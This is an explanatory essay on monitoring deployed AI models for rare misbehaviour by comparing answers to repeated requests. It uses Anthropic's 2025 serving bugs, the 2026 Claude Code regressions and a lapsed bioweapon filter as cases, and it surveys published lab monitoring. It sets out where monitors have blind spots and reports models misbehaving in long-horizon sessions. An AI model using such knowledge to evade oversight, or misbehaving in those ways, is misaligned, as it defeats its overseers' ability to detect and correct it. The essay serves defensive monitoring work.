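| Routing | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 30 days |
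| Output corruption | Very unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8 days |
| Compiler error | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made it much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

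According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened a public incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. It said detailed reports from users helped it find the causes.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so the engineers struggled to find examples. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms, such as Thai characters in an English answer or errors in code, which made the reports hard to connect.

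An average can hide such a fault. Suppose 1% of answers normally differ from the usual one, but 3% do on the affected servers, which handle 0.8% of requests. Among 100,000 repeated requests, the fault raises the total number of differing answers from 1,000 to 1,016, which is well within normal variation. But the affected servers produce 800 of the answers, and 24 of these differ instead of the expected eight. A monitor that recorded which server produced each answer could detect this increase.

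The copies would need to come from different users, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. A user who got an answer from a faulty server and tried again in the same conversation would probably have got another answer from that server.

Repeated requests would have been especially useful for the compiler error, since the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The error depended partly on how many requests the server processed in the same batch, and it could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

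Afterwards, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate calculation behind the compiler error with an exact one. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

All three faults were accidents, so they are only indirect evidence about deliberate misbehaviour. They show that a problem in one of every 125 requests can last for weeks in a service with many attentive users. A behaviour that occurred in one of every 10,000 requests would be 80 times rarer, though one seriously harmful act might be easier to notice than a slightly worse answer. Comparing servers can reveal a fault that affects only some of them, but misbehaviour that comes from the model itself would occur on every server that runs it.

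### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time from changes to its products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse for some users:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on April 7 after complaints.
- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it happen at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
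- On April 16, it told the model to write shorter answers. A broader set of tests later linked this to a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

As in 2025, Anthropic's own use and tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic again thanked users whose reports included specific, reproducible examples.

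The three changes would have affected a monitor that compares repeated requests in different ways. The first changed a setting but not the text of the request, so a fingerprint of the text would still have matched, and the monitor could have compared answers from before and after the change. The second removed part of the request before it reached the model. The model may then have given a normal answer to an incomplete request, so comparing identical requests would probably have revealed nothing. The third changed the system prompt, which changed every fingerprint that included it. To compare old and new answers, the monitor would have had to be designed to ignore the system prompt.

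A safeguard can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. It found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

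An operator could guard against this by comparing the number of requests each monitor examines with the total traffic. The operator could also send harmless test cases at regular intervals to check that each monitor still raises an alarm.

### Privacy and limits on storage

A monitor can compare a new answer only with answers that the service has kept. Suppose copies of a request arrive at random, once every T days on average, and the service deletes everything after W days. The chance that the store contains an earlier copy when a new one arrives is

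1 − e^(−W/T).

If the service keeps answers for 30 days, the chance that it still has an earlier answer to the same request is 63% for a request that arrives once a month on average, but only 8% for one that arrives once a year. If it keeps them for a week, the chance for the monthly request falls to 21%. Short retention therefore hardly affects comparisons for very popular requests, but it prevents many comparisons for moderately rare ones.

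The service could keep fingerprints and counts for longer than the text, but these aren't fully anonymous. Anyone who obtained the stored fingerprints could hash a guess, such as "hello", and check for a match. Including a key in the hash calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Some business customers don't let a provider store any of their requests. The provider can still check each answer as the model writes it, but can't compare it with later ones. The customer could run the comparison on its own computers, since it already has the requests and answers and knows which fields matter.

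Privacy rules also limit what a provider can study. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A monitor under the same rule would have fewer copies of each request to compare.

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. An AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. This is useful for finding common tasks or many accounts that behave alike. But a summary can leave out the one wrong figure in an answer, so such a system would need an additional comparison step to find rare departures.

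### Matching across customers

Combining traffic from many customers would give the monitor more copies to compare. Suppose 50 companies each send the same request 20 times, and the model misbehaves on 1% of the copies. Each company has an 18% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Together, they would get about ten bad answers, and the monitor would find a cluster.

Most companies write their own system prompts, so full requests from different companies rarely match. If the monitor compares only the user's message, it will flag differences that come from the system prompts, such as one shop allowing 30 days for returns and another 14. Pooling requests across companies works best for questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the company, such as how to convert miles to kilometres.

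Comparing requests across customers raises a confidentiality problem, because a flag could reveal to one customer what another had asked. The provider could keep the results to itself and compare a request only after several customers have sent it. Some contracts may still forbid combining customers' data.

### The cost of review

Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day, and a fifth of the answers belong to groups large enough to compare. At one false alarm per 1,000 of these answers, the monitor would raise 200,000 false alarms a day. If a person took two minutes to review each one, the service would need more than 800 full-time reviewers.

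An AI model could review the flags first. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain, enough work for eight or nine people. The operator would also need to know how many real cases the AI reviewer dismissed, and could estimate this by including known bad answers among the flags.

Repetition can reduce the review work further. When a reviewer decides that "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both acceptable, the monitor can store the decision and stop flagging either answer to that request. The most common requests would soon need little review, at least until the model changes.

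### When the model changes

A new model can usually answer the same request differently, so the old answers no longer show what is normal. If eight answers are enough to show which one is clearly the most common, a request that arrives 100 times a day will have a new baseline in about two hours. One that arrives once a day will take more than a week. A service that changes its model or system prompt every few days might never establish a baseline for such requests.

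The operator could avoid the wait by sending popular requests to the new model before release. Sending 200 popular requests 25 times each would produce only 5,000 answers. Reviewers could then examine the requests whose usual answer had changed. They might also find input-determined misbehaviour that the old model didn't have, before it reached any user.

Another option is to release the model gradually. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality. During a rollout, the old and new versions answer many of the same requests on the same day, so differences between their answers to those requests can't come from changes in what people ask.

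### What laboratories say about their own monitoring

Most kinds of monitoring that AI companies describe examine one conversation or session at a time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions classifiers that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. These classifiers mainly target misuse by users, not deliberate misbehaviour by the model.

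Anthropic also monitors its own employees' use of its models. One of its risk reports covers automatic monitoring of internal Claude Code sessions after they take place, and another analyzes how effective such monitoring is. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company runs two such monitors on internal traffic and varies how much of it they sample. Internal traffic is a sensible priority because employees often use new models first and give them access to important systems.

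OpenAI uses AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user became unhappy. The judges assess whether something the model did wrong could explain the change, and software then groups the cases by theme. The flagged conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This is a practical way to choose which conversations to read, but it depends on the user noticing that something is wrong.

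*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitor for models that work for hours or days. The monitor follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI tested it by rerunning a small set of past cases in which a model had misbehaved. It caught considerably more misbehaviour than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be of low severity. The model didn't always misbehave again in the reruns, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI couldn't recreate the original conditions perfectly, so a rerun without misbehaviour doesn't show that the new safeguards would have stopped the original action.

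Google (2026) includes monitoring and remediation after launch in its description of responsible development, but gives little detail about how they work.

No laboratory seems to have described a monitoring system that looks for the odd answer among many copies of a request that users happen to repeat. OpenAI's deployment simulation is probably the closest published practice, but it does not look for such answers. Some laboratories may have a system like this without having described it, since companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their monitoring.
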